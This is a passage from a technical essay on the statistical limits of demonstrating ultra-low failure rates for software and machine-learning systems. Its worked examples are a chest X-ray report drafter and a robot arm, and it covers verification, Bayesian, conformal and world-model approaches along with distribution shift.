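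Butler and Finelli then examined ways around this, including finding and removing faults, plotting how the failure rate falls, and extrapolating. In an earlier experiment on six programs, the first program's failure probability had dropped from 98% to under 0.1% per input after six corrections. Butler and Finelli calculated that even if the trend continued smoothly all the way to the target, finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini show the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Returns diminish because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, leaving those that rarely cause failures.

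Another way to try to avoid an ultra-long test is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together in only about 3 runs per trillion, or roughly $10^{-8}$ an hour at one run a second. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate that the system's failure probability in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. The same would hold for two drafting models that check each other, since a faint pneumothorax is harder for both to detect.

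A modest experiment also cannot establish that versions fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and shared failures occur once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no shared failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

Littlewood and Strigini arrive at a similar limit through Bayesian statistics, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes a claim. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a system survives another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of surviving another thousand, and it takes a billion to give even odds of surviving another billion. Someone who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand-hour test must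 have believed it almost as firmly before the test began, and would need evidence from outside the test to support that belief.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to learned systems on public roads, starting from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To show that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. The true distances are higher, because these calculations ignore uncertainty in the human death rate.

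Bounding the rate of less severe outcomes takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that demonstrating the human rate takes 3.9 million failure-free miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a message to a system safety mailing list, argued that crashes might be the better measure, because seat belts and airbags will go on preventing deaths whoever is driving. By his reading of the graph, 100 cars could cover the necessary million miles in a year. This approach tests how often the cars crash and relies on existing data for how often crashes kill. It works only if a self-driving car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's, since a car that crashes half as often but kills twice as many people per crash causes just as many deaths.

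### What the arguments leave open

All three works prove limits on what testing can show, but none proves that a system is unsafe. A program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but its makers cannot learn this from feasible testing before release. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, while another acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

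Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call it absurd to suppose that the same limit applies to every system. What a developer can show depends on the system, the other evidence available and how much testing the developer can pay for. People often cite their arguments for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini had set no number. Their 1993 paper did report a UK nuclear guideline under which designers could never assume a failure probability lower than $10^{-4}$ per demand for safety-critical software. That corresponds to about 30,000 failure-free tests, which is expensive but possible.

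Butler and Finelli also found that testing can establish very low failure rates per hour for a system that rarely receives inputs and can be tested quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, testing to their ten-hour mission target takes 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second, 32 years for one with a single input an hour, and 16 days for one with a single input a month. They set this exception aside because flight controls cannot wait an hour between inputs. Protective systems that act only in an emergency, and some diagnostic software, are much closer to the cases with infrequent inputs.

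Learned models are therefore usable only for a range of failure limits. Suppose a hospital with 500 pneumothorax patients a year wants the drafter to omit no more than one of them a year on average. Demonstrating that limit, 0.2% per demand, would take 1,497 failure-free tests. But the drafter's omission rate is 4%, so it would almost certainly fail within the first hundred or so. If the arm had no scanner, its model would have to meet PL d's limit of 0.002 unprotected movements a year. At 2,000 reaches a year, that is one failure per million reaches, and the manufacturer would need 3 million failure-free reaches to demonstrate it, which testing alone will not deliver.

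### What each test costs

A model that takes a tenth of a second per image could process a million stored X-rays in 28 hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that other doubts then limit what the tests can show, above all whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the oracle, the procedure that decides if an answer is correct, gets it right. Butler and Finelli had earlier pointed out that a tester must also judge each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

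A radiologist has to judge the drafter's output. If comparing a draft with the image takes five minutes, judging 2,995 drafts takes about 250 hours, which a company can afford. Judging 3 million takes 250,000 hours, or nearly 150 years of one person's working time. Collecting the X-rays also takes time. A hospital that sees 500 pneumothoraces a year needs six years to collect 2,995 cases and 6,000 years to collect 3 million.

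The company could have another model judge the drafts, but bounding the judge's errors would again take human work. To show that the judge overlooks at most 1% of omissions, the judge must catch every one of 299 omissions that radiologists have confirmed. With a drafter that omits 4% of pneumothoraces, radiologists would have to check about 7,500 drafts to find that many. Even this may not be enough, because both models can miss the same cases. If both overlook the same faint pattern in one case per thousand, the automated test will never count those omissions, so no number of clean results could support a bound below 0.1%.

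A robot can run tests only as fast as its motors move. If one reach with a dummy hand takes a minute, including the time to put everything back, 2,995 reaches take 50 hours. Three million take 5.7 years of continuous testing. Ten arms would cut that to seven months, if they all ran the same model and nobody updated it in the meantime. A simulator is far faster, but a simulated reach counts as a test of the real arm only if the simulator reproduces whatever would make the real arm fail, including how a gloved hand looks among the goods.

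## Bounds that rest on more than testing

Testing alone will not establish a bound as tight as one dangerous error per million reaches of the robot arm, so the manufacturer must also rely on something else. That could be a proof about the software, what engineers believed before testing, an assumption about how the model's scores behave, leaving hard cases to a person, or a mathematical model of the surroundings. Each of these depends on an assumption, and the bound can be wrong if that assumption is false.

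### Proofs about the model itself

Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property for every input in a region, including untested inputs. For a neural network, an engineer writes the property as a mathematical constraint and uses a solver to search for an input in the region that violates it. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the failure rate in that region is zero, and this result needs no confidence level.

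The usual example is ACAS Xu, a set of small neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Levy and Perl recount that Katz and colleagues proved exact safety properties of these networks, which have about 300 neurons each. Each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so once a solver fixes which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, or about $10^{90}$. Solvers can discard most of them in bulk, but the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Approximate verifiers, which sometimes return "unknown", can handle larger image classifiers, but nothing close to a model with billions of parameters. A solver also needs the model's parameters, which a company that builds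 on someone else's foundation model may not have.

The drafter would be hard to verify even if it were small, because nobody can write "shows a pneumothorax" as a constraint on pixels. Engineers usually prove robustness instead, meaning that small changes to a given image do not change the model's answer. If the model misses a pneumothorax in the original image, a robustness proof shows only that it also misses the pneumothorax in every similar image.

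Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2022), find yes-or-no proofs of limited use for a different reason. A single bad input near an image makes the proof fail, and the failure doesn't show how common such inputs are. They prefer to measure the proportion of nearby inputs that the model gets wrong and weight it by how often each kind of input occurs in use. This gives the probability of misclassification per random input, which a risk calculation needs. They also keep each neighbourhood small enough that every input in it should have the same correct label, which reduces the cost of labelling because a person needs to label only one image per neighbourhood. The result is again a statistical claim, and it is wrong if a neighbourhood is too large or the assumed pattern of use is inaccurate.

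### Proving part and sampling the rest

A proof that covers only some inputs can still save a great deal of testing. Suppose a solver proves that a program never fails except on a share $w$ of the inputs it will receive. If the program fails with probability $p_R$ within that share, its overall failure probability is $w\,p_R$. To show that this is at most $\tau$ with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

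$$n \approx \frac{3w}{\tau}$$

failure-free tests, all drawn from the unproved share. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, work this out for a limit of $10^{-9}$. Testing alone takes 3 billion runs. If the proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, 3 million are enough, and if it covers all but a millionth, 3,000.

The paper on the DiSE tool illustrates the idea with a small safety monitor that takes a whole number as input. A single solver query proves that the monitor always returns "safe" for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of use. The fault can occur only at 50 or above, under a condition that may be too complicated for the solver. Ordinary random testing would reach that region only about once in 176 runs, so DiSE draws inputs directly from it.

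DiSE splits the input space along the program's own branches. At each step it runs either a solver query or a batch of tests, whichever it expects to reduce uncertainty more for the effort required. The margin of error is the statistical uncertainty in the regions it has sampled plus the entire probability of any region it has neither proved nor sampled. The bound stays valid whenever the tester stops, unlike an ordinary bound, because DiSE uses a confidence sequence, a set of intervals, one for each possible number of tests, that are all correct together with 95% confidence. These intervals are somewhat wider than ordinary ones.

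Ray and Thakkar ran DiSE on 126 programs from a software verification competition. It found the exact rate for 59 of them, while a method that relied on the solver alone found it for 51. The median margin of error was 0.003 for DiSE and 0.043 for the solver-only method. Plain sampling never gave an exact rate, but its median margin was only 0.0005. DiSE, which combines the solver with sampling, did best on rare events. One test was to determine whether an event's probability, 0.67%, was above or below a nearby threshold. DiSE settled this in about 520 runs, while plain sampling had not settled the closest cases after 200,000. For events more common than about 1%, plain sampling took less computation.

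Ray and Thakkar started with 601 programs and removed those that the tool could not process, that crashed or ran too long, or that had no variable input. None of the 126 that remained is a neural network. The method is poorly suited to a learned model such as the drafter, which performs essentially the same multiplications for every X-ray and so has no meaningful branches by which to divide the inputs. The bound also assumes that the tester knows exactly how often each input occurs, and DiSE requires the input variables to be independent. Independence may be a reasonable assumption for a few sensor readings, but neighbouring pixels in an X-ray are far from independent.

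The method is more promising for the ordinary code around a model. Suppose engineers prove that the arm's controller keeps every movement too slow and weak to injure anyone, whatever the model outputs, except when the arm carries a heavy crate. If one reach in a thousand involves a heavy crate, the engineers need about 3,000 failure-free reaches with heavy crates to support a limit of one dangerous error per million reaches. At a minute each, that is 50 hours of testing instead of 5.7 years. The weak point is the one-in-a-thousand figure, which comes from watching how people use the arm. If a new contract makes heavy crates ten times as common, the same proof and tests support a limit of only one dangerous error per 100,000 reaches.

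### Using what engineers believed beforehand

Engineers often have good reasons to trust a simple design before they test it. Bayesian statistics can combine this belief with test results, but it normally requires a prior distribution, which assigns a degree of belief to every possible failure rate. Nobody holds beliefs that detailed, and if an assessor chooses a prior for convenience, that choice may determine the result more than the evidence does.

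Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and colleagues developed, asks for much less. The assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior distribution that is consistent with them. Suppose the assessor has a belief of strength $\theta$ that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to claim that it is at most a larger value, $p_L$. The least favourable prior puts all of $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p_L$, where failure-free tests do the least to discredit it. After $n$ tests without failure, the belief that the claim is true is therefore at least

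$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p_L)^n}$$

For example, let the claim be a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and let the assessor be 90% sure beforehand that it is at most 1 in 10,000. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for a belief of 95%. This takes 830 failure-free tests, whereas the exact bound takes 2,995. With a prior belief of only 50%, it takes 3,270, so a weak belief saves nothing. (Here the 95% measures how strongly the assessor should believe this particular claim, not how often the method works over repeated use.)

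The belief must also be about a rate well below the claimed one. If the claimed rate is 1 in 1,000 and the assessor is 90% sure only that the true rate is no higher, the least favourable prior puts all its probability just on either side of that value. Failure-free tests can't distinguish between rates that close, so the assessor's confidence stays at 90% however many tests follow.

A single failure is even more damaging. Someone who states only that they are 90% sure the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 could be 90% sure that it is zero. One failure rules out a rate of zero, so the worst-case belief in the claim falls to zero. The assessor can fix this by also stating, before testing, a belief that the rate is at least 1 in 100,000. Supporting the claim then requires about 5,400 tests with one failure, compared with about 4,740 for the exact bound.

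The method is strongest when engineers have good reason to believe that a component is free of faults. If an assessor is 50% sure that the component cannot fail at all, after a thousand hours without failure the chance of surviving another thousand is at least 83%, and the chance of surviving any longer period is at least 50%. For an observer with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini calculated a 50% chance of surviving the second thousand hours.

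Someone still has to justify the belief. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier work combined prior knowledge with operational data without discussing where to obtain that knowledge. They offer robustness evidence as one source. An assessor might defend a 90% belief in the arm's protective stop by pointing to a short, inspected program and decades of experience with similar circuits. The assessor has no comparable basis for believing that the drafter omits fewer than 1 in 10,000 pneumothoraces, and the drafter's test results contradict that belief.

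### The Levy and Perl certificate

Levy and Perl would have the developer apply two existing statistical tools after a public authority has set the failure limit and the domain of input variations, such as glare or sensor noise of a given strength. Neither tool needs access to the model's internals. RoMA estimates how often variations of one input make the model fail, and gRoMA extends the estimate to a whole category of inputs.

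RoMA generates random variations of a single image within the permitted domain and runs the model on each. For each variation, it records the highest confidence the model assigns to any wrong answer. It then tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, RoMA rescales them with a standard formula and repeats the test. It uses the mean and spread of the fitted curve to calculate the probability of a failure, defined as a wrong answer's score crossing a set limit.

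gRoMA draws a random sample of images from one category, such as pictures that contain a pedestrian. It applies RoMA to each image that the model classifies correctly, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The model passes if the total is no higher than the authority's limit.

gRoMA starts only from images the model already gets right, so it excludes the most obvious failures. In the test of 1,000 X-rays with a pneumothorax, the drafter omitted the finding in 40. The same procedure would discard those 40 and test whether noise could cause errors on the other 960. If noise caused none, the certificate would show a failure rate near zero for a product that omits 4% of pneumothoraces. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an answer as good only if it is both stable and correct.

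The assumption of a normal distribution matters most for very low failure rates. A probability of $10^{-9}$ lies six standard deviations from the mean, far beyond anything in a sample of a few thousand, so the estimate comes from the fitted curve and no observation can check it. Suppose one variation in 10,000 hits a pattern that makes the model fail completely. A sample of 1,000 variations has a 90% chance of missing it. The sampled scores might then fit a bell curve well and yield an estimate of $10^{-9}$, which is 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so lead to certifying an unsafe system. Hoeffding's margin doesn't help, because it covers only the random choice of images and treats each RoMA result as exact.

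RoMA has some empirical support. On the small ACAS Xu networks, its results came within 1% of the true probabilities, which an exact method computed by dividing up the whole input space. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and did not finish within 24 hours on slightly larger problems. For a language model with random typing errors in its input, where the scores often failed the normality test, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94% in two cases, compared with true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. These are good estimates, but the second understates the failure rate, so RoMA's output is not an upper bound by itself. An accuracy of a tenth of a percentage point is also too coarse to verify a limit of $10^{-9}$.

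In the automatic braking example, the limit of $10^{-9}$ is per hour, but gRoMA's result is per image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per image could mean up to $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ failures an hour. Levy and Perl's proposed risk budget has no term for the number of images per hour.

The required sample is also impossible. Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance for a limit of $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence, but they don't give the figure. It is

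$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

images, even if every estimated failure probability is zero. At a thousand images a second, the run would take 73 million years. A developer could instead apply one random variation to each of 4.6 billion randomly chosen images and count every wrong answer. If there were none, the exact bound would establish the same limit after 53 days of computing, with no assumption about normal distributions. It would still need 4.6 billion labelled images.

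For the braking system, Levy and Perl give no sample size, measured failure rate or resulting bound. They call the example a structured proof of concept and leave a full validation on a real system to future work. Their conclusion that it "produces a concrete, auditable certificate" is hard to accept, because the example shows how a developer would apply the procedure but does not yet provide a certificate.

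Their suggested remedy for scores that are not normally distributed is to narrow the domain of variations until the scores fit, and to mark the rest openly as uncertified. This is honest if users see the marking. But the authority was supposed to fix the domain before testing, and the revised domain would depend on where the statistical method works. For example, a language model's certificate would no longer cover typing errors, although hospital staff would still make them.

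The drafter could not use RoMA as it stands, because a written report has no single runner-up score. The limit fixed in advance is the more useful part of the proposal, and a regulator could combine it with the exact binomial bound instead of with RoMA.

### Leaving the hard cases to a person

Conformal risk control is a family of methods for deciding when the drafting model should leave an X-ray to the radiologist. The manufacturer uses a set of cases with known answers, called a calibration set, to choose a confidence score below which the model produces no draft.

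The original version, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, guarantees an average. Suppose the manufacturer has 1,000 calibration X-rays with a pneumothorax and wants at most 2% of such patients to receive a draft that omits it. If $k$ is the number of omissions among the issued drafts, the rule chooses the loosest cut-off for which

$$\frac{k+1}{1000+1} \le 0.02$$

and therefore tolerates 19 omissions. The exact 95% bound would tolerate only 12. The difference arises because the conformal guarantee averages over all the calibration sets that the manufacturer might have drawn. Some would give a cut-off that is too loose and others one that is too strict. With 19 omissions in 1,000, the true rate for this particular drafter could easily exceed 2%.

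The limit is also an average over patients. Suppose the drafter has a 1% limit overall, and a tenth of its X-rays come from portable bedside machines. It could still meet the limit while omitting 5% of pneumothoraces on the bedside X-rays and about 0.6% on the rest. A patient in intensive care, where bedside X-rays are common, would then get much less protection than the certificate suggests.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, examined a stricter version, in which the average risk among issued outputs must stay below the target with 90% confidence. Wang and colleagues give the same type of guarantee with the exact binomial bound. Trying many cut-offs would normally make it more likely that one passes by luck. Kotte deals with this by starting at the strictest cut-off, loosening it step by step and stopping at the first failure.

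The study used eight datasets and six open-weight language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Tasks included answering questions, finding names in text and extracting data into a fixed format. Kotte compared three ways of calculating the bound: Hoeffding's inequality, a betting test, and the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the variation in the sample. In the betting test, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each case that the risk is below the target. If the risk is at or above the target, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten units, so reaching ten counts as a pass.

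The table shows how many of 179 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score passed at each target.

| Target risk | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 (0%) | 9 (5%) | 12 (7%) |
| 10% | 9 (5%) | 17 (9%) | 19 (11%) |
| 15% | 18 (10%) | 22 (12%) | 24 (13%) |
| 20% | 24 (13%) | 24 (13%) | 25 (14%) |
| 30% | 42 (23%) | 35 (20%) | 41 (23%) |
| 40% | 57 (32%) | 48 (27%) | 55 (31%) |

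Even these low shares overstate how well the method works. Between 5% and 20%, the betting test produced 80 passes, but 72 of them came from extracting data into a fixed format, which the models already did almost perfectly. On the other tasks, it produced 8 passes in 628 attempts.

Better statistics would not change this much, because the models were wrong too often. Kotte proves a minimum for how often a system must stay silent. Let $\mu$ be its error rate when it answers everything and $\alpha$ the target. If it answers a share $c$ of cases with an error rate of at most $\alpha$, and every case it declines would have been an error, then $\mu \le \alpha c + (1-c)$. The share it declines must therefore be at least

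$$1 - c \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

The largest model had an average error of 24% at finding names in news articles, so it would have to decline at least 15.6% of the articles to meet a 10% target. To cut its omissions from 4% to 1%, the drafter must decline at least 3% of the X-rays that show a pneumothorax.

That minimum assumes a score that identifies exactly the X-rays on which the drafter fails, and real scores are far less accurate. Outside the fixed-format task, two common scores based on the model's own word probabilities were often little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The best general score came from asking the model the same question ten times and checking how often the answers agreed. If a score is no better than chance, the drafter can meet a target below $\mu$ only by declining every X-ray. Each declined X-ray also reduces the time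 the software saves the hospital.

The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases. When Kotte calibrated and tested on the same kind of data over five random splits, only 1 of 409 certified combinations exceeded its target on the test data. When he calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, 14 of 16 attempts exceeded a 10% target, and the other two met it only by declining nearly everything.

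### Guarantees from a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) aims to bound harm itself, whereas every method described so far bounds how often software gives a wrong output. The proposal combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification within that world model. The proof can be probabilistic, showing, for example, that the chance of crushing a hand is below one in a million each time a robot reaches. A small, trusted program can check the proof, so even an untrusted AI system could write it.

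Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider what to do when nobody knows which world model is right. They keep many hypotheses, update the belief in each as data arrive, and judge a proposed action by the plausible hypothesis under which it would be most harmful. A mathematical result sets the threshold for "plausible". If the initial belief in the true hypothesis is at least $\pi$, the chance that this belief ever falls below $0.05\pi$ is at most 5%, so the system can ignore every hypothesis below that level and still have at least a 95% chance of keeping the true one.

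For the arm, one hypothesis might be that glove-shaped objects in crates are always goods, and another that one in ten is a worker's hand. Suppose that, given the data, the first hypothesis has a probability of 99.9% and the second 0.1%, and that moving onto a hand causes a serious injury 30% of the time. Averaged over both hypotheses, the risk of moving is 0.003%. If $\pi$ is 1%, the cut-off is 0.05%, so the second hypothesis is kept and the bound on the risk is 3%. With a limit of 0.1% per movement, the arm would move if it relied on the average but stop if it relied on the bound.

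The bound holds only if the true hypothesis is on the list and starts with a reasonable probability. This is plausible for a short list of possible objects. But a rich model of a workshop has an enormous number of hypotheses, each starting with a tiny probability, and the system must then guard against so many far-fetched dangers that it might never move. Calculating the probabilities exactly would also be infeasible, and an approximation could drop the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues present the bounds as theoretical results and leave turning them into a practical safeguard as an open problem.

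The world model is also the weakest part of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. A proof about the arm applies only to the equations used to model it and its surroundings, and those equations would have to cover friction, worn brakes, reflections that confuse the cameras, and what a startled worker does next. Even perfect equations need accurate starting conditions, such as where every person and object in the room is. The human body is even harder to model. Whether a missed pneumothorax kills a patient depends on the size of the air leak, the state of the other lung and how soon someone notices, and no existing model predicts this for an individual from first principles.

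Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can be conservative instead of complete. It needs to include everything that could happen, and it can safely include much that could not. For the arm, this is fairly convincing. Instead of predicting the worker's behaviour, an engineer can assume that a hand may move in any direction at up to 2 metres a second. If the arm always stops within 0.3 seconds, a hand can cover at most 0.6 metres in that time. An arm that starts to stop whenever anyone is within 0.6 metres of the space it could still sweep through will therefore be still before a hand reaches it. This proof involves no physiology and hardly any psychology. It does rely on the stopping time, the top speed and the sensor, all of which engineers can measure, and on nobody lunging at the machine.

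The same approach gives a much weaker bound for the drafter. Without a model of radiologists or of lungs, the conservative assumption is that nobody corrects an omission and that every omission leads to a serious injury, which raises the bound from 0.31 serious injuries a year to 26. The arm's manufacturer can compensate for a crude model by adding distance, though this slows the work. The drafter has no equivalent margin, so its manufacturer must collect data on what people do with the drafts.

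## Whether the tests represent actual use

A statistical bound applies only to the population from which the tester drew the cases. If the drafter omits 40 of 1,000 pneumothoraces at three university hospitals, the 5.2% bound covers patients and equipment like those at the three hospitals, but not a rural clinic with an older X-ray machine. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that the measured rate can change for the same model if the tester changes how they obtain an output or the rule for scoring it.

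### Different patients and hospitals

A distribution shift is a difference between test conditions and conditions of use. It can raise the failure rate even if the model performs as before on every type of patient. Suppose the drafter omits 13% of pneumothoraces on X-rays from portable bedside machines and 3% on all others. If a tenth of the test cases come from bedside machines, the overall omission rate is 4%. In a hospital where half of such cases come from bedside machines, the rate is 8%, above the 5.2% bound. According to the National Academies, this often happens when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital moves to one that serves a very different population, such as military veterans.

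A model may also have learned a pattern that holds only where its data came from. Petersen and colleagues cite a system for diagnosing hip fractures that relied mainly on patient traits and hospital procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray. Tests at the same hospital would not reveal that reliance.

The best-known medical case is the software company Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages organs. Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. With that many cases, sampling error is tiny. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations in Michigan. The study measured the area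 under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan study found 0.63. A patient who triggered an alert had only a 12% chance of having sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The two AUCs differ both because the patients were different and because the AUCs partly measure different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician began treating it. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored alerts that came after treatment had started.

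Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, better than the first version at every site. But the cut-off needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged across sites from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale. The site that needed 14 would have caught far fewer cases with a cut-off of 37.

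Even at one hospital, the result depends on what counts as a demand. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when each hospitalization counts as one demand, but 0.62 when each prediction does.

Large generative models can perform much worse on images from a different hospital. In *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three models, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters each, on X-ray collections from intensive-care patients at a US academic hospital, outpatients at a US research hospital and patients at a Spanish regional hospital. They compared more than 345,000 answers about six findings with each collection's own labels. CheXagent, a chest X-ray specialist model, missed between 8% and 44% of positive cases in the intensive-care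 collection, depending on the finding. On the Spanish images, it missed 89% of enlarged hearts and every labelled case of the other five findings, including pneumothorax. MedGemma, a general medical model, reported no findings in 21,862 answers about the Spanish images when it had to describe all six together.

Some of these groups were very small. Missing six out of six cases shows only that the miss rate is above about 61%, at 95% confidence. The collections also differ in how sick the patients were and in how software extracted the labels from the original reports. CheXagent's internal probabilities still ranked positive cases above negative ones 69% of the time on the Spanish images, so those images did contain usable information.

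In *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift*, Sun, Jiang and Chen (2026) studied software that writes whole reports, as the drafter does. They trained an older type of report generator on each of two public collections and ran it on the other. Medical trainees found major omissions in 12 to 15 of every 35 reports, depending on the direction and settings. In one run, 569 of 575 reports were word-for-word copies of another report in the set, which a radiologist reading one fluent report at a time would have no way to notice.

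Some classifiers lose little AUC at other institutions. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, the drop was only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points. But a stable AUC is weak evidence about missed cases, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, while a product has to apply a cut-off. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), measures that depend on a cut-off fell much more sharply than AUC. The classifier that performed best on its own dataset had a sensitivity of 0.1% on another, so it missed almost every positive case there.

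### Dependent cases

The bound of roughly $3/n$ after $n$ failure-free tests requires independent cases. X-rays from one hospital share machines, staff and local habits, so if the drafter fails on one of them, it is more likely to fail on others. The within-hospital correlation $\rho$ measures this, from 0 for no connection to 1 if all of a hospital's cases pass or fail together. With $m$ cases from each hospital, the variance of the measured failure rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

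$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D}$$

Suppose the drafter passes 3,000 tests, 300 from each of ten hospitals, and $\rho$ is 0.05. The design effect is $1 + 299 \times 0.05$, or about 16, and the effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 190. The rough bound is then 1.6% instead of 0.1%.

More X-rays from the same ten hospitals would hardly help. The effective sample size cannot exceed $10/0.05 = 200$, so the bound stays at 1.5% or above even with a million images. If the manufacturer instead takes 30 cases from each of 100 hospitals, the total is still 3,000 tests, but the effective sample size is about 1,220 and the bound is about 0.25%.

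Measured correlations can be much larger than 0.05. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, put each of 120 prompts to four models five times. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. A tester who runs the drafter repeatedly on the same X-rays likewise gets fewer independent results than the number of runs.

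The effective sample size is also an approximation. It matches the variance but is not an exact replacement for $n$ in a guarantee (*The Exceedance Design Effect*, 2026). It also depends on the quantity being estimated. In one experiment, 1,000 dependent records were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) found in simulations that accurate intervals also need a correction for the small number of groups, which here is ten.

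A test with no failures makes this worse, because nobody can estimate from it how strongly failures cluster. The manufacturer has to take $\rho$ from earlier studies or assume a high value. Suppose one hospital in ten has a machine on which the drafter always fails. There is a 35% chance that ten randomly chosen hospitals would include none of these, and the test would then record 3,000 passes for a product with a 10% failure rate. If $\rho$ could be as high as 1, the 3,000 cases count as only ten, and the exact bound is 26%.

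### Wrong reference answers

To count failures, a tester compares each output with a reference answer, usually from radiologists or their earlier reports. In the study by Yu and colleagues, a medical imaging researcher reviewed 150 X-rays without seeing the models' answers. Her agreement with the collections' labels had a kappa of 0.50, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The sample deliberately included many suspected errors, which probably lowered the kappa.

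Such errors limit what a test can demonstrate. A model gives a wrong answer only if it disagrees with the reference or agrees with a wrong reference, so

$$P(\text{model wrong}) \le P(\text{model disagrees with reference}) + P(\text{reference wrong})$$

As with an automated judge, the test doesn't count a mistake that the model and the reference share. A reference that is wrong in 2% of cases therefore can't support a bound below 2%. The model may well share the reference's mistakes if it learned from reports by the same radiologists. But a perfect model would appear to fail in about 20 of 1,000 tests, and the exact bound would be 2.9%.

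The test can also understate the drafter's omission rate if it includes only pneumothoraces that radiologists found. Suppose radiologists miss 1% of all pneumothoraces and the drafter omits every one of these too. If the test shows an omission rate of 4%, the true rate is about 5%.

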